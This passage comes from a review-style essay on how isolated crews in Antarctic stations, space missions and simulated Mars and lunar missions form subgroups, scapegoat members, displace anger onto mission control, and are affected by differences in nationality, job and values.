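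The two theories fit together reasonably well at the South Pole. Scientists and trades workers there differ in education and employer as well as in job, so the dividing line between them is probably strong every winter. That line can explain why year C split mainly where it did, but not why years A and B didn't split in the same place. Explaining that difference requires something that changed from year to year, such as the roles. A similar dividing line that includes language may explain why, as Cantisani and colleagues found, the French and Italian members at Concordia increasingly kept company with people from their own country.

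Some crews split along lines that nobody could have predicted from a crew list. In Mars-105, a 105-day simulated Mars mission, members grouped by personal values. The eight people sealed into Biosphere 2, an experimental closed habitat in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993 split into two factions of four.

### A simulated crew that lost a member

In *A tale of three teams*, Lungeanu, DeChurch and Contractor (2023) followed a split almost week by week in SIRIUS-21, an eight-month simulated lunar mission that began in November 2021 in the NEK chamber in Moscow. The six crew members were three Russians, two Americans and an Emirati, and half were women.

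Twice a week, the crew members named the crewmates who had kept them motivated, those they had relied on for leadership, those who had made tasks harder, and those they would want with them on a three-year space mission. The researchers asked the same questions of two teams of students in the United States, who did many of the same group tasks over the same eight months but lived normal lives.

On day 32 one crew member broke her arm on a training machine and had to leave for surgery. Before the accident, crew members chose one another as companions for the three-year mission. Afterwards, two of the remaining five chose each other, and another two chose nobody. The fifth chose everyone, and one member of the first pair sometimes chose the fifth in return. This pattern lasted until the end. Each pair contained one Russian and one American, so the division did not follow nationality, and Lungeanu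 and colleagues report that it did not follow sex either.

Leadership also changed after the accident. The researchers counted someone as a leader if at least two crewmates named them. Before the accident, the crew had two leaders who relied on each other, which the researchers regard as the best arrangement. Afterwards, the crew had a single leader in 67% of the surveys, two or more who did not rely on each other in 27%, and none in 7%. Part of this change may come from the counting rule, because two nominations are harder to get from four crewmates than from five.

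The researchers conclude that losing a member triggered the split. That may be right, and the crew were aware of the division when researchers spoke to them after the mission. But two surveys a week would have given only about nine readings before day 32, all from the first month, which is also when the crew at Concordia felt most united. The number of crewmates named as making tasks harder had been rising before the accident, then fell, and began to rise again around the middle of the mission. So the crew may already have been heading for trouble. Comparison with the student teams can't settle this, because neither team lost a member partway through.

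It is also doubtful that the second pair was a subgroup. They chose nobody for a three-year mission, not even each other, which looks more like withdrawal by two people who had each had enough of their current mission than like a rival camp. The question measures whether people want to go on living together, and someone could answer "nobody" while still eating and working with everyone.

Even so, the SIRIUS-21 and year C crews were both united early on, then in each crew one member stopped taking part in group life and the others did not find a way to replace what that person had contributed. Lungeanu and colleagues mention no comparable loss in SIRIUS-19, an earlier four-month mission with a multinational crew, and that crew formed no subgroups. SIRIUS-19 was also half as long as SIRIUS-21, so the comparison is weak.

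### A crew that grew together

Subgroups can also disappear. *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience* (Milanov, Vlaev and colleagues, 2026) examines Bulgaria's summer expedition to Livingston Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, in 2024 and 2025. The researchers interviewed 28 members before departure and 36 after the return, and an observer lived at the station for about a month. Between 18 and 30 people were there at a time.

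The crew started out divided. People who had been to the base before bonded quickly and got on with their work, while newcomers asked basic questions and wandered about looking for something to join. Scientists and logistics staff also kept apart at first, mostly because their workdays followed different patterns. These two divisions often overlapped, forming the kind of faultline Lau and Murnighan described.

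After about a month most of these cliques had dissolved, and nearly everyone interviewed afterwards described a single team. The expedition leader had held meetings for the whole station, mixed the groups in work crews that he changed regularly, and declared days without alcohol when people were tense. Mixed work crews mean that a person's job no longer determines whom they spend the day with. The setting also helped. One member said he could dislike the mountaineer holding his rope above a crevasse and still trust him with his life.

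Several things make the story rosier than it might otherwise be. The observer noted early friction over who should do which work, which some members played down when they looked back. The expedition was a source of national pride, which gave people a reason to describe it favourably. The researchers also did not link each person's two interviews, so they could compare only what the group as a whole said before and after.

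The length of the stay matters even more. Members stayed for three to twelve weeks in summer, and people came and went throughout. Year C was also united after twelve weeks. The Bulgarian case shows that early divisions need not last, but it can't show whether the same leader and methods would have kept the crew together until the ninth month of a polar winter.

### When subgroups do little harm

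People in any crew of more than a few will prefer some companions to others, and trying to stop them would be pointless. *Formation and Transformation of Relational Networks During an Antarctic Winter‐Over* (Weiss and Gaud, 2004) provides evidence on when this matters. It compares a daily record of who sat with whom at meals during a winter-over at a French Antarctic station with the station physician's diary.

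Weiss and Gaud concluded that people needed relationships that were "stable but not exclusive". A man might sit with the same two friends most evenings without harm if he sometimes sat elsewhere and others could join his table. Relationships mattered to the group even when the physician did not describe them as pleasant. His descriptions became more negative about a month before the isolation ended, when people were also homesick.

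The idea fits what happened at the fishing camp, where the captains lived in two bunkhouses and never merged into one group. One captain from each bunkhouse spent most of his time with men from the other, and the jester belonged to both groups. Many of the captains were also related. These ties gave people regular reasons to cross between the groups, even during the strike.

People can be outside a subgroup without being shut out by it. In year A, which had the best morale, six people lived fairly independently at the edge of the crew. Year C also had six people in no clique, but it had no large, open group for them to join when they wanted company. Spending evenings alone could therefore have been comfortable in year A and lonely in year C. This is a guess, though, because the mood scores cover whole crews and can't be separated out for those twelve people.

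How much a division harms a crew probably depends on how it affects the work. Scientists who relax in the library and mechanics who relax in the bar can run a station well if they still eat together and tell each other when a generator is failing. The danger is greater when each side has its own leader, because there is then no one both sides will accept to settle a dispute about repairs. By October, the year C crew had three candidates for overall leader.

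## How does a crew come to blame one member, or outsiders?

A crew may agree on whom it dislikes even when it cannot agree on a leader. While the year C crew at the South Pole was splitting into cliques, more than two-thirds of its members named the same person as a deviant. We can't tell from one crew how common that is. The best numbers come from Vallacher and colleagues, who counted complaints about crewmates among 326 men in 17 winter-over crews between 1964 and 1972.

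### Many complaints, few targets

Each man had named the colleagues he had come to see differently since first meeting them. The researchers used the unfavourable answers to calculate the percentage of each crew who complained about someone (the complainers) and the percentage whom someone complained about (the targets). Seymour had earlier found that crews with more complainers also scored higher on questionnaires about hostility, so the method seems to detect conflict.

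Crews with more complainers tended to have fewer targets, with a correlation of −0.41. If the men chose their targets at random, more complainers would mean more targets. In a crew of 20, for example, five men who each complained about one random colleague would name four or five different men on average, while 15 would name about eleven. The negative correlation therefore suggests that something draws the complaints towards the same few people.

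With only 17 crews, though, this is weak evidence. The figure falls short of the roughly 0.48 needed for significance in a two-sided test, and the researchers' claim that it is significant fits a one-sided test. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.09. The question also missed any man whom everybody disliked from the first week onward. The men who were counted had mostly made a better impression at the start and disappointed people later.

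The link with leaders' opinions is much stronger. The Navy officer in charge and the civilian scientific leader rated every man on ten qualities, such as emotional stability, industriousness and likability, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each crew. Leaders gave lower ratings to crews with more complainers and higher ratings to crews in which more men were the targets of complaints.

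| Correlation across the 17 crews with: | More complainers | More targets | More mutual friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' ratings of the crew (average of ten) | −0.71 | +0.70 | none significant |
| Members' ratings of how well the crew got on | −0.10 | −0.47 | +0.21 |
| Members' ratings of what the crew accomplished | −0.10 | −0.46 | +0.24 |
| Depression | +0.27 | +0.05 | −0.62 |
| Anxiety | +0.27 | −0.13 | −0.65 |

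Vallacher and colleagues think that anger concentrated on a few men disrupts a crew's work more than mild irritation spread over many. But they add in a footnote that when many men complained, a substantial proportion of the complaints were about the group's leaders. So the crew was sometimes complaining about the same people who rated it. An officer whom most of his men resent may well rate them badly even if they work well. A bad officer could also have caused both the complaints and the poor work. The ten ratings all came from the same two people at each station, so they amount to one finding rather than ten.

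The targets may have deserved some of the complaints, since a leader makes decisions that affect everyone for a year and some will be wrong. The men gave reasons for their complaints, but Vallacher and colleagues report only how many men complained and how many were targets. At least some of the targets held the highest positions at the station, which is evidence against the common picture of the scapegoat as the weakest or oddest member of a group.

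### Why friendship and conflict had different effects

Crews with more mutual friendships reported less depression, anxiety, insomnia and hostility, but their leaders did not rate them higher. Crews with more complainers got worse ratings from their leaders but did not report significantly more symptoms.

Vallacher and colleagues argue that work and well-being depend on different things. A mechanic and a meteorologist can keep a station running without being friends, as long as hostility doesn't stop them from cooperating. Well-being depends more on having someone to be close to, and a man at the South Pole has to find that person within his crew. The researchers even suggest that a man is better off having an enemy than having no relationship with anyone.

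Another possible explanation is that depressed men listed fewer friends, since each man reported both his friends and his symptoms. But the men also reported the complaints, and one would expect depressed men to complain more. The link between complaints and symptoms was weak, which gives some support to the researchers' explanation.

These correlations compare whole crews, so they can't show that the men without friends were the ones with symptoms. Palinkas found that men with little need for company often did well over the winter. Both findings could be true if a crew with many friendships is calmer for everybody, including men who prefer to be alone.

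Members thought their crew got on worse when there were more targets, which is the reverse of the leaders' view. One likely reason is that in a crew with few targets, most people are not among them. Eighteen men who complain about the same two colleagues may sincerely report that the crew gets on well. The average satisfaction score could then be high in crews where a few people are having a miserable winter. The correlation of −0.47 is only on the edge of significance, but this possibility is a good reason to look at individual answers as well as averages.

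### From being different to being blamed

Reviews of research on space crews often describe scapegoating as the last step in a sequence. Gangeme, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Look Behind Team Composition for Long Duration Spaceflight*, write that a person or subgroup that does not integrate into the crew may withdraw or become isolated, and that the isolated person is then at risk of hostility and often becomes the scapegoat for the crew's problems. They cite one earlier publication for both steps and give no figure for how often this happens.

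Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had named all the parts of this sequence long before. In *Socio-Cultural Issues During Long Duration Space Missions* (1991), he warned that multinational crews might scapegoat and isolate people who seemed different, split into subgroups, withdraw from one another and take out their anger on people on Earth. But he presented these as separate problems, not as steps that each led to the next.

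Researchers have often observed both differences between crew members and withdrawal, but they have much less evidence that one causes the other. Altman and Haythorn's isolated pairs of sailors drew apart within ten days, although many of the pairs had been matched for similar personalities. Some of Palinkas's winterers spent most of their leisure time alone and were content. Difference and withdrawal can each occur without the other.

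Where researchers recorded the order of events, hostility usually came before withdrawal. The organiser of year C's dinner parties withdrew because of harassment. In Sandal's simulation, the crew quarrelled openly and one member ended up excluded. Earls described submarine crews that quickly rejected newcomers who failed to get on with their shipmates, and he did not mention the newcomers keeping to themselves first. Withdrawal may therefore be more often a result of hostility than its cause. It could still lead to blame, because someone who skips the evening meal can't answer gossip, and the others may stop noticing the work that person does.

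Another reason Year C fits the sequence badly is that the person who withdrew was apparently not the one the crew called a deviant. The crew disapproved of the person who had apparently done the harassing.

The hardest part of scapegoating to observe is blame for troubles the person did not cause, because a researcher needs to know where the troubles came from. A hospital shows this more clearly than any polar station. *The Process of Scapegoating in a Neonatal Nurses' Group* (Oehler and Perault, 1986) describes a weekly support group for eight nurses who cared for critically ill newborns. The nurses repeatedly complained about their head nurse and other supervisors, who were not in the group.

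At the tenth session, the day after a baby had died, several nurses wondered how a colleague who had cared for him was coping. They dropped the subject when she arrived. She raised it only near the end, and then talked mainly about her anger at the head nurse, who had told her she would get over it. In an earlier session, the therapists asked whether the nurses' concerns about the babies were similar to their complaints about the administration. The nurses replied that the administration could change but the babies could not.

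This is better evidence of scapegoating than a list of complaints, because the nurses had an obvious source of distress that nobody could do anything about, and the therapists could watch the conversation move away from it. But the therapists expected people to use blame as a defence against grief, which shaped how they interpreted what they heard. The nurses also went home every night, unlike an isolated crew. The case shows how a group might come to blame one person, but not how often isolated crews do it.

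Oehler and Perault follow the psychotherapist Saul Scheidlinger in defining scapegoating narrowly, to include a wish to drive the person away. A nurse who wants the head nurse gone can hope for a replacement, but nobody can leave a closed station before spring, which may be why crews exclude people instead.

### When the blamed person is part of the trouble

Oehler and Perault thought much of the criticism of the head nurse was scapegoating, but they also recognised real problems on the unit and thought the supervisors in some ways invited hostility. Scheidlinger held that scapegoats range from wholly innocent people to more or less willing ones.

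Crews sometimes have good reason to blame someone and sometimes do not. The people at McMurdo who ostracised the Mount Erebus climbers had a real grievance. If the year C deviant did drive the crew's main organiser out of social life, the crew had good grounds for its opinion. In other cases a crew blames someone who only reported a problem, as sometimes happens to people who complain of harassment. Counting complaints would not distinguish these cases.

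Much blame is probably partly deserved. For example, a station's heating might fail and the electrician might take a day longer than he should to repair it, while the wrong spare parts, delivered in the summer, delay the repair by another three weeks. The crew would be right that he was slow, but they would be scapegoating him if they held him responsible for all the weeks without heat.

Researchers could distinguish scapegoating from ordinary annoyance by combining methods they already use. Johnson and colleagues collected ratings every month at the South Pole. If crew members also named the people who annoyed them each month, and the station logged breakdowns, missed duties and bad news from outside, researchers could check whether complaints about one member rose after setbacks that no crew member had caused. For example, if a cancelled flight delayed everyone's return by two weeks and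 complaints about an unpopular member rose straight afterwards, that would be good evidence of scapegoating, even if he was also lazy. If complaints rose only after he missed a shift, the simpler explanation would be that his behaviour annoyed people.

A study like this would need many crews, and crew members would have to trust that nobody at the station could read their answers. Gaining that trust would be difficult at Concordia, where the doctor who runs the experiments lives with the rest of the crew.

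### Groups that keep members who do not fit

In 1959, the sociologists Robert Dentler and Kai Erikson argued that groups often allow and sustain deviant behaviour because it helps the group stay stable, and that they resist pushing the deviant out. They thought a group channels tendencies its members already have, and did not claim that it can make anyone behave oddly.

Their examples were Quaker groups and squads of army trainees. According to a lecture outline from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Quakers responded to an odd member with tolerance and care, which are central to their religion. Trainees helped a bumbler in their squad, which reduced tension and brought the unit together. Helping him also let the men show what the outline calls "feminine emotions", which they presumably had few other chances to do in the army.

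Another example is the court jester at the Alaskan fishing camp, whom Johnson and Miller described in 1983. Johnson and colleagues note that he was a low-status man who lived in the higher-status bunkhouse. When the captains sorted one another into groups, they said he belonged to everyone and was the bridge between the two bunkhouses.

It is less clear how well the camp treated him. The mock funeral is uncomfortably close to what a bullied man might go through, except that he was apparently willing. The surplus fish he received afterwards usually came in small amounts, and the giver's relatives had priority over him. He had a secure but low position in the group.

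His poor fishing mainly hurt him and his own crew. At a polar station in winter, a bad electrician can endanger everybody, so the others have more reason to be angry with him. This difference may matter a great deal, but the army squads complicate the explanation. A clumsy trainee makes work for the others, and yet they helped him. Military squads and fishing camps also break up after a few months at most, and people may find it easier to be patient with a bumbler through basic training than through a polar winter.

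The South Pole crews suggest that a deviant need not split a group. Year A was the most united of the three, yet between one-third and two-thirds of its members named one person as a deviant. Year C, which agreed more strongly on its deviant and had fewer people to hold it together, fared much worse. This is only one comparison, but the harm a difficult member does may plausibly depend partly on how much else is going well.

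Groups can respond to someone who doesn't fit by looking after them, making a joke of them or driving them out. Laboratory groups often reject people who keep disagreeing with them, but strangers who meet for an hour have little reason to find a role for one another. An isolated crew has more reason to do so because it depends on each member's work, such as the electrician's, for months.

### Anger at people outside

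Crews can also direct their anger at outsiders, who are safer targets than its actual cause. Psychologists call this displacement. In *Psychiatrist Gains Otherworldly View of Mental Health* (Psychiatric News, 2009), Kanas said that people under stress who can't talk about it may redirect their frustrations onto people outside the group. In orbit, the natural target is mission control, because controllers are far away and an astronaut who criticises a crewmate still has to depend on that person for help.

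Kanas and his colleagues tested this in two NASA-funded studies, one of 13 astronauts and cosmonauts on the Russian space station Mir and one of 17 on the International Space Station. The studies also included 186 American and Russian mission control staff. The missions lasted between four and seven months. Everyone answered a weekly questionnaire about mood, relations within the group and the working environment, and the crews also answered it before and after the flight. Kanas, Ritsher and colleagues (2005) report in *Human Interactions in Space* that 88% of the eligible crew members took part, and that they completed 70% of the possible in-flight sessions on Mir and 83% on the International Space Station.

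*Psychology in deep space* (Kanas, 2015) reports significant evidence of displacement in studies of space crews, and a space station simulation in Beijing later produced similar results. According to SpaceRef's *Crewmember and Crew-ground Interactions During International Space Station Missions (Interactions)* (2001), when Mir crew members were tense and unhappy, they also tended to believe that the people on the ground didn't care about them and weren't giving them enough support. Kanas also reports that neither mood nor relations within the crew changed significantly over the missions, and that crews with more supportive commanders were more cohesive.

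Displacement would produce that pattern, but so would bad support. If controllers change the timetable three times in one day, the crew will be tense and will rightly feel badly supported. There is some reason to think that crews had real grievances. Kanas describes a survey by Tomi and colleagues of 75 astronauts and cosmonauts and 106 mission control staff, in which both groups rated poor coordination between the space organisations as the biggest problem. In Kanas's own studies, American crew members reported significantly more work pressure than the Russians, and he told Psychiatric News that the Americans may really have had more work.

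Kanas also said that controllers gave crews tremendous support, for example by arranging family calls and surprise packages. If so, a crew that felt neglected was probably being a little unfair. But this was a general impression, and a proper test would need a weekly record of what the ground did, such as late schedule changes and unanswered requests. Evidence of displacement would be that crews complained more about the ground in weeks when they had quarrelled among themselves and the controllers had done nothing unusual.

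The finding that mood stayed stable is also somewhat uncertain, because astronauts missed 30% of the sessions on Mir and may have been more likely to skip the questionnaire in bad weeks. Jack Stuster analysed the private journals of ten astronauts on the International Space Station and found 20% more interpersonal problems, including conflicts with crewmates, in the second half of the missions. These astronauts weren't necessarily the people Kanas studied, but a journal may well reveal irritation that a questionnaire misses.

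Gushin and colleagues found that crews in space told the ground less over time and filtered what they did say, which the team called "psychological closing". Crews also talked more to some controllers than to others, and came to see some outsiders as opponents. Crew members might filter their answers to questionnaires in the same way, since those also go to people on the ground. The crew would then look more united, and more unhappy with outsiders, than it was.

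The Mir study also included people in an obvious minority, since each American was typically alone on a Russian-led mission where everyone spoke Russian. As the missions went on, crew members felt less supported by their own commanders, and SpaceRef reports that this was especially true of the Americans. So being different went with feeling isolated, the early part of the sequence that Gangeme and colleagues describe. The results come from only five American astronauts, and as reported they don't show whether the Russians blamed the Americans for anything.

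### Why a common enemy unites a crew only briefly

Anger at outsiders may unite a crew only briefly. Johnson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Johnson and Finney, write that an outside threat can pull a group together, but that the effect tends to be short-lived. Once the threat lessens, old tensions tend to get worse.

Blaming the controllers does nothing about the crew's original quarrel. If two astronauts are annoyed that a third never cleans the galley, a shared grievance about the timetable may give all three something else to talk about for a week. But the galley will still be dirty when the timetable improves, and the two will have put up with it for longer. Oehler and Perault argue that people in any group usually can't resolve a conflict while they are directing their hostility away from its real target.

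A group of nurses went through something similar. At first they seemed united by anger at the head nurse. By the end of the third month, attendance had dropped noticeably, and some members complained that the group's support felt phoney because the nurses were still criticising one another behind their backs on the ward. The group then began to blame nurses on other shifts.

The fishing camp also had an outside opponent, the company that was refusing the captains' price. Yet Johnson and colleagues write that the captains might easily have turned on one another during the strike, and they credit the jester with helping to prevent this. In Sandal's simulation, the crew was aggressive towards mission control around the middle of the stay and had excluded one of its own members by the end. Anger at outsiders did not prevent the exclusion, though a crew of three is too small to support a general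 rule.

Nobody can yet say whether blaming outsiders usually replaces blaming a crewmate or accompanies it. Vallacher and colleagues counted complaints about crewmates but not about the authorities at home. Kanas used questionnaires to measure tension and support but did not ask members to name the crewmates they were angry with. The answer would affect how mission control should respond, because controllers should tolerate a good deal of unfair criticism if it spares someone in the crew, but should ask what is going on if it is an early sign that the crew is in trouble.

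Tolerating displacement is harmful whether the crew blames one member or outsiders. Gangeme and colleagues connect displacement with groupthink, in which members agree too readily in order to keep the peace and come to hold stereotyped views of outsiders. Such a crew tells ground controllers less, so the controllers are less likely to hear that one member is being treated badly, and that member may have nobody else to tell.

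Kanas suggests regular "bull sessions" in which the crew airs its problems before they get worse, but he does not report a trial of them. Such a session could help two people who are annoyed with each other, but it might go badly for one person who annoys everybody, because the others could join in accusing that person. Oehler and Perault pass on advice from group therapy that would reduce this risk. The therapist should begin by asking how the group came to settle on the scapegoat, because discussing the scapegoat first can confirm the group's belief that this person is the problem.

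## Does mixing nationalities, jobs or values divide a crew?

Several reviewers of research on space crews warn that a crew is most likely to turn on the member who is least like the others. If they are right, polar programmes and space agencies could prevent some scapegoating by choosing people who are alike. But crew members differ in many ways, and some differences seem to matter much more than others.

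### Differences that show and differences that don't

Team researchers distinguish surface-level differences, which a stranger can guess after a short meeting, from deep-level differences, which take longer to notice. *Team Composition Issues for Future Space Exploration* (Bell, 2015), a review of 28 studies of crews in space or similar conditions, classes age, race, education and profession as surface-level, and personality, values and abilities as deep-level. Nationality and first language are usually obvious too.

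In ordinary workplaces, visible differences matter less as people get to know each other, and hidden ones, such as values, matter more. A technician who has just met a physicist may expect him to be impractical. After a month of working together, the technician knows whether this physicist can mend a pump and no longer relies on the stereotype. But by then he has also learned that the physicist doesn't think he should have to help with the cleaning.

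Bell found that hidden differences also become more important over time in isolated crews. It is less clear that visible differences fade, because they kept their influence in some crews. The French and Italian members at Concordia preferred their compatriots most strongly in month nine. Nicolas, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *Social, occupational, and cultural adaptation during a 12-month wintering in Antarctica*, found that social support and work performance varied with members' profession and cultural background. But in the Bulgarian summer expedition, early divisions by job had mostly disappeared after a month.

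One likely reason is that language and job affect daily life as well as prompting stereotypes. Speaking a second language at dinner may be as tiring in the ninth month as in the first, and a person's job determines whom they spend the day with. Getting to know someone changes neither of these, though it might well stop age or religion from mattering.

Hidden differences don't always cause trouble either. According to Bell, people tend to get on with those who have similar values and a similar need for company. But a difference in the need for dominance can help, because someone who likes to direct others gets on better with a person who doesn't than with someone who also wants to be in charge.

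### Fifteen Antarctic crews

The best-known evidence that variety harms isolated crews comes from the US Navy's psychiatric research unit. *Group Compatibility in Restricted Environments* (Gunderson, 1967) covers 15 crews of scientists and Navy men at small American stations in Antarctica. After about six months of isolation, the men answered questions about how well their whole crew got on, and the researchers averaged each crew's answers into a compatibility score. They then checked whether crews whose men varied more on a given characteristic, measured by the standard deviation, had lower scores.

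Crews got on worse when their members differed more in the size of their home community, the number of hobbies they strongly liked, and several needs and attitudes. These included the needs for autonomy and achievement, the need to look after others, the emphasis they put on tasks, and dependency (how far they wanted other people to take charge). Differences in age, education and frequency of worship had no significant link with compatibility.

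Gunderson had expected something like this, because he thought the differences that mattered would be those that affected whether people worked together and took part in the group. Everyone at a small station shares the housekeeping, for example. Differences in churchgoing don't affect that work, but a man who badly wants to be independent may resent the rota, and a man who cares about the group may resent him for it.

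With only 15 crews, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age or education. The researchers also tested many characteristics, so some links may have appeared by chance. The original report, *Group Homogeneity, Compatibility and Accomplishment* (1967), calls the findings exploratory.

The result for education is particularly weak, because the crews probably didn't differ much in how varied their education was. All of them combined scientists with Navy tradesmen. Gunderson gives typical numbers for four stations, and the share of scientists ranged from 4 in 14 at Hallett to 5 in 9 at Palmer. If we code each scientist as 1 and each Navy man as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.45 at Hallett and 0.50 at Palmer, while a crew made up entirely of either group would have scored 0. We therefore learn almost nothing from the study about whether the divide between scientists and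 tradesmen harms a crew.

Compatible crews also said they had accomplished more, with correlations of 0.84 early in the winter and 0.86 late in it. But the same men answered both sets of questions, and Vallacher and colleagues later found that crews' opinions of themselves mostly didn't match their leaders' opinions of them. The correlations may show only that crews that get along think well of their work.

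Gunderson's team also compared pairs of men. They measured how similar the two men were in their attitudes, hobbies, personality and preferences in friends, and counted how often either chose the other on seven questions about liking and esteem. In most crews, more similar pairs tended to choose each other more often, but in some there was no link and in others the link ran the other way. The team found no clear evidence that the link was stronger in harmonious crews, or that it was stronger among Navy men than among scientists.

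This makes the result for whole crews harder to explain. If variety harmed crews because unlike people dislike each other, the pairs should have shown that dislike consistently. Variety might instead harm crews by making it hard to agree on common rules, such as how much time people owe to the group. Gunderson suggested that similarity may matter mainly between leaders, or between people who have to deal with each other often.

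### Six men in a Moscow chamber

Two groups of researchers interpreted the 2009 Mars-105 simulation in Moscow differently. The crew were two Russian cosmonauts (one the commander), a Russian doctor, a Russian sports physiologist, a German engineer and a French airline pilot. Three of the Russians spoke limited English, and the German and the Frenchman spoke limited Russian. Such a crew seems likely to split into Russians and Europeans.

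*Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) describes a crew that split into three pairs, two of which joined a Russian with a European. After the mission, crew members were asked whom they had felt closest to, and their answers agreed strongly on these pairs across five interviews. The two men in one pair shared so little language that they could barely talk to each other.

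The researchers then looked at a personal values questionnaire that the men had filled in every month. One pair put more weight than the others on pleasure and enjoyment. Another pair valued tradition, conformity and the welfare of those around them. The third pair was less distinctive, but both men scored low on conformity and tradition. Sandal and colleagues concluded that planners should consider values when they choose a crew.

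The evidence that nationality had no effect is weaker than it looks. Six people can form three pairs in 15 ways, and in 12 of those the German and the Frenchman are in different pairs. This crew's two mixed pairs would therefore form four times out of five if nationality had no effect, but they would also be fairly common if it had a modest effect. The evidence for values has a different weakness, because the researchers knew who the pairs were before they looked for what each pair had in common. With ten values to compare, two people will usually share something.

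The dispute over food also shows how hard it is to separate values from events. The two men who valued enjoyment disliked the fixed diet, ate too little and lost weight, more than 10 kg according to one of them. After day 45 the organisers gave them different food, and one recalled that the others "looked at us with hungry eyes", so the pair tried to eat apart. Over the same period, the crew blamed more of its tension on differences in how much people valued pleasure and cared about one another. Sandal and colleagues think the men's values helped to cause the dispute. But the two men's enjoyment scores also rose during the mission, and people who have been hungry for a month may well value good food more. The questionnaire can't show whether the tension came from a clash of values or from resentment about unequal meals.

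Tension over tradition also rose, mostly after day 70, when the organisers gave the crew more independence and delayed its messages to the outside. The men who valued tradition and conformity clashed with others over following instructions, and one of them accused the commander of neglecting the cleaning and putting his own entertainment before work. One crew member said the Europeans followed instructions from outside "like blind" while the Russians found their own way. Another thought the difference depended on professional experience, since cosmonauts are used to working from written procedures. We can't tell from this crew which explanation is right, because both cosmonauts were Russian.

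The men described little tension overall, and several said they had deliberately avoided confrontation. They may have had less need than a polar crew to get along, because they could leave the chamber at short notice.

According to Gangeme and colleagues, another group of researchers who studied the same six men found that cohesion had fallen by the middle of the stay, and that members then preferred talking in pairs to talking as a whole crew. They also found that pairs formed between people who saw themselves as similar, mainly in values. Yet the researchers regarded their data as closely supporting the hypothesis that a culturally mixed crew risks failing to unite.

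Their other explanation seems more convincing. They linked the pairs to the crew's lack of clear roles and of a strong leader who could bring everyone together. The complaint about the commander fits this, and so does the South Pole, where the crew that split into cliques had no agreed leader by October. If they are right, shared values may decide who pairs up with whom, but people retreat into pairs because nobody is holding the larger group together.

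Values may also change during a mission. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* compares 12 cosmonauts on the International Space Station with the crews of Mars-105 and Mars-500. In all three groups, people put less weight on the well-being of others as time went on. If most members become a little less considerate, a crew can grow tenser without their values moving further apart.

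### Language and the lone outsider

The SIRIUS simulations also give little support to the idea that crews split by nationality. Both pairs in SIRIUS-21 consisted of a Russian and an American. The SIRIUS-19 crew was a good candidate for a split, with three Russian women, one Russian man and two American men. The formula for faultline strength gives such a crew about 0.76 out of 1 on nationality and sex, compared with about 0.53 if each nationality had been half men and half women. Yet the crew formed no subgroups in its four months together.

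Work and private life may also merge over a long mission. University of Tsukuba's *Blurring of Task-Related and Private Boundaries for Interpersonal Relationships* describes five participants in SIRIUS-21 whose work and private relationships became harder to separate in the second half of the 240-day mission. Their performance did not fall, but in a crew with fixed jobs, this merging could spread divisions at work into private relationships.

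Astronauts and cosmonauts have agreed in surveys that a crew needs a common language, and international Space Shuttle crews named cultural differences as a source of strain in their debriefings, according to Sandal and colleagues. Language differences contributed to the breakdown in relations in SFINCSS-99, an earlier Moscow simulation in which one group eventually shut a hatch on another. Sandal and colleagues suggest that people notice language problems more when they are already tense, which could explain why the Mars-105 crew, who mostly liked one another, did not complain about them.

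If so, surveys may exaggerate how much damage language does, because people who have quarrelled often look for a reason and a misunderstanding is a polite one to give. Ritsher (2005), in *Cultural Factors and the International Space Station*, argues that cultural differences between Americans and Russians add to the risks of a mission, but that little is known about how far these differences apply to astronauts. An American and a Russian who have both spent years in technical training may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours at home.

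Differences in nationality or language have most clearly done harm when one person differed from the rest of the crew. A Czech astronaut who visited the Soviet station Salyut 6 felt isolated and said that the Russian cosmonauts kept him from working because they were afraid he would make a mistake. In a simulated Mars mission in the Arctic, a member whose first language differed from everyone else's reported feeling isolated and under pressure to conform. The lone Americans on Mir also came to feel less supported by their commanders.

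Each case has another possible explanation. The Czech astronaut was a visitor on somebody else's station, and the cosmonauts might have been just as protective of their equipment with an inexperienced Russian. But the three cases resemble one another, and none of them involves subgroups. Two crew members who share a minority language may form a clique, while a lone speaker can't but has nobody to relax with. Planners who worry only about splits could easily overlook that person's isolation.

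### Five countries' stations

Comparing crews from different countries might show whether nationality itself affects how people live together. In 1997 Palinkas began a project to compare the American South Pole station with India's Maitri, China's Great Wall, Russia's Vostok and Poland's Arctowski. The researchers planned to follow the four foreign stations for three years, recording who associated with whom, whether members agreed on roles, and how much conflict they saw. They also planned to measure morale and well-being.

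In *Cross-cultural differences in psychosocial adaptation to isolated and confined environments*, Palinkas, Johnson and colleagues (2004) examined how far people's adaptation depended on national culture. They focused particularly on whether a culture was individualist, putting a person's own goals first, or collectivist, putting the group's first.

The comparison included only one station per country, so it is hard to tell whether Russian and Polish crews differed because of their nationality or their station. The Russian station, Vostok, is high on the inland ice, and Gunderson named it one of the two most extreme inhabited places on Earth. The Polish station, Arctowski, is on the coast near South America. A crew of any nationality might be more withdrawn at Vostok because of the altitude and cold.

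Johnson and colleagues concluded from the series that crews differed greatly even when they had the same culture, station and formal organisation and were about the same size. The three American winters at the South Pole are the best-documented example. Crews from one country can range from a single group to three cliques, so knowing a crew's nationality doesn't help much in predicting whether it will hold together.

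The comparison also covered crews from single countries, so it can't show what happens when nationalities live together. People from two countries with calm crews might still find a mixed crew difficult if their habits are incompatible. For example, Chinese members might expect the station leader to settle a dispute that American members expect to talk through themselves.

Shared norms may help mixed groups. In *Making the Most of Diversity*, Chatman, Sherman and Doerr (2015) used laboratory and field data on groups whose members came from the same or different nations, and argued that a collectivist orientation reduces the disruption that mixing causes. Palinkas similarly wrote in *Sociocultural Influences on Psychosocial Adjustment in Antarctica* that people with different backgrounds build a common culture over the winter. If so, a leader may do better to strengthen the crew's own habits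 than to match people's habits beforehand.

### Choosing similar people or arranging different ones

This research supports two views of variety. One is that variety is a risk that organisers should reduce when they select people. Gunderson thought crews would work better if their members were more alike in certain needs and attitudes, and Gangeme and colleagues argue that it is easier to pick compatible people than to force harmony on incompatible ones. The other view is that variety divides a crew only when several differences split it into the same groups, and that crews of similar people may get along well but agree too easily.

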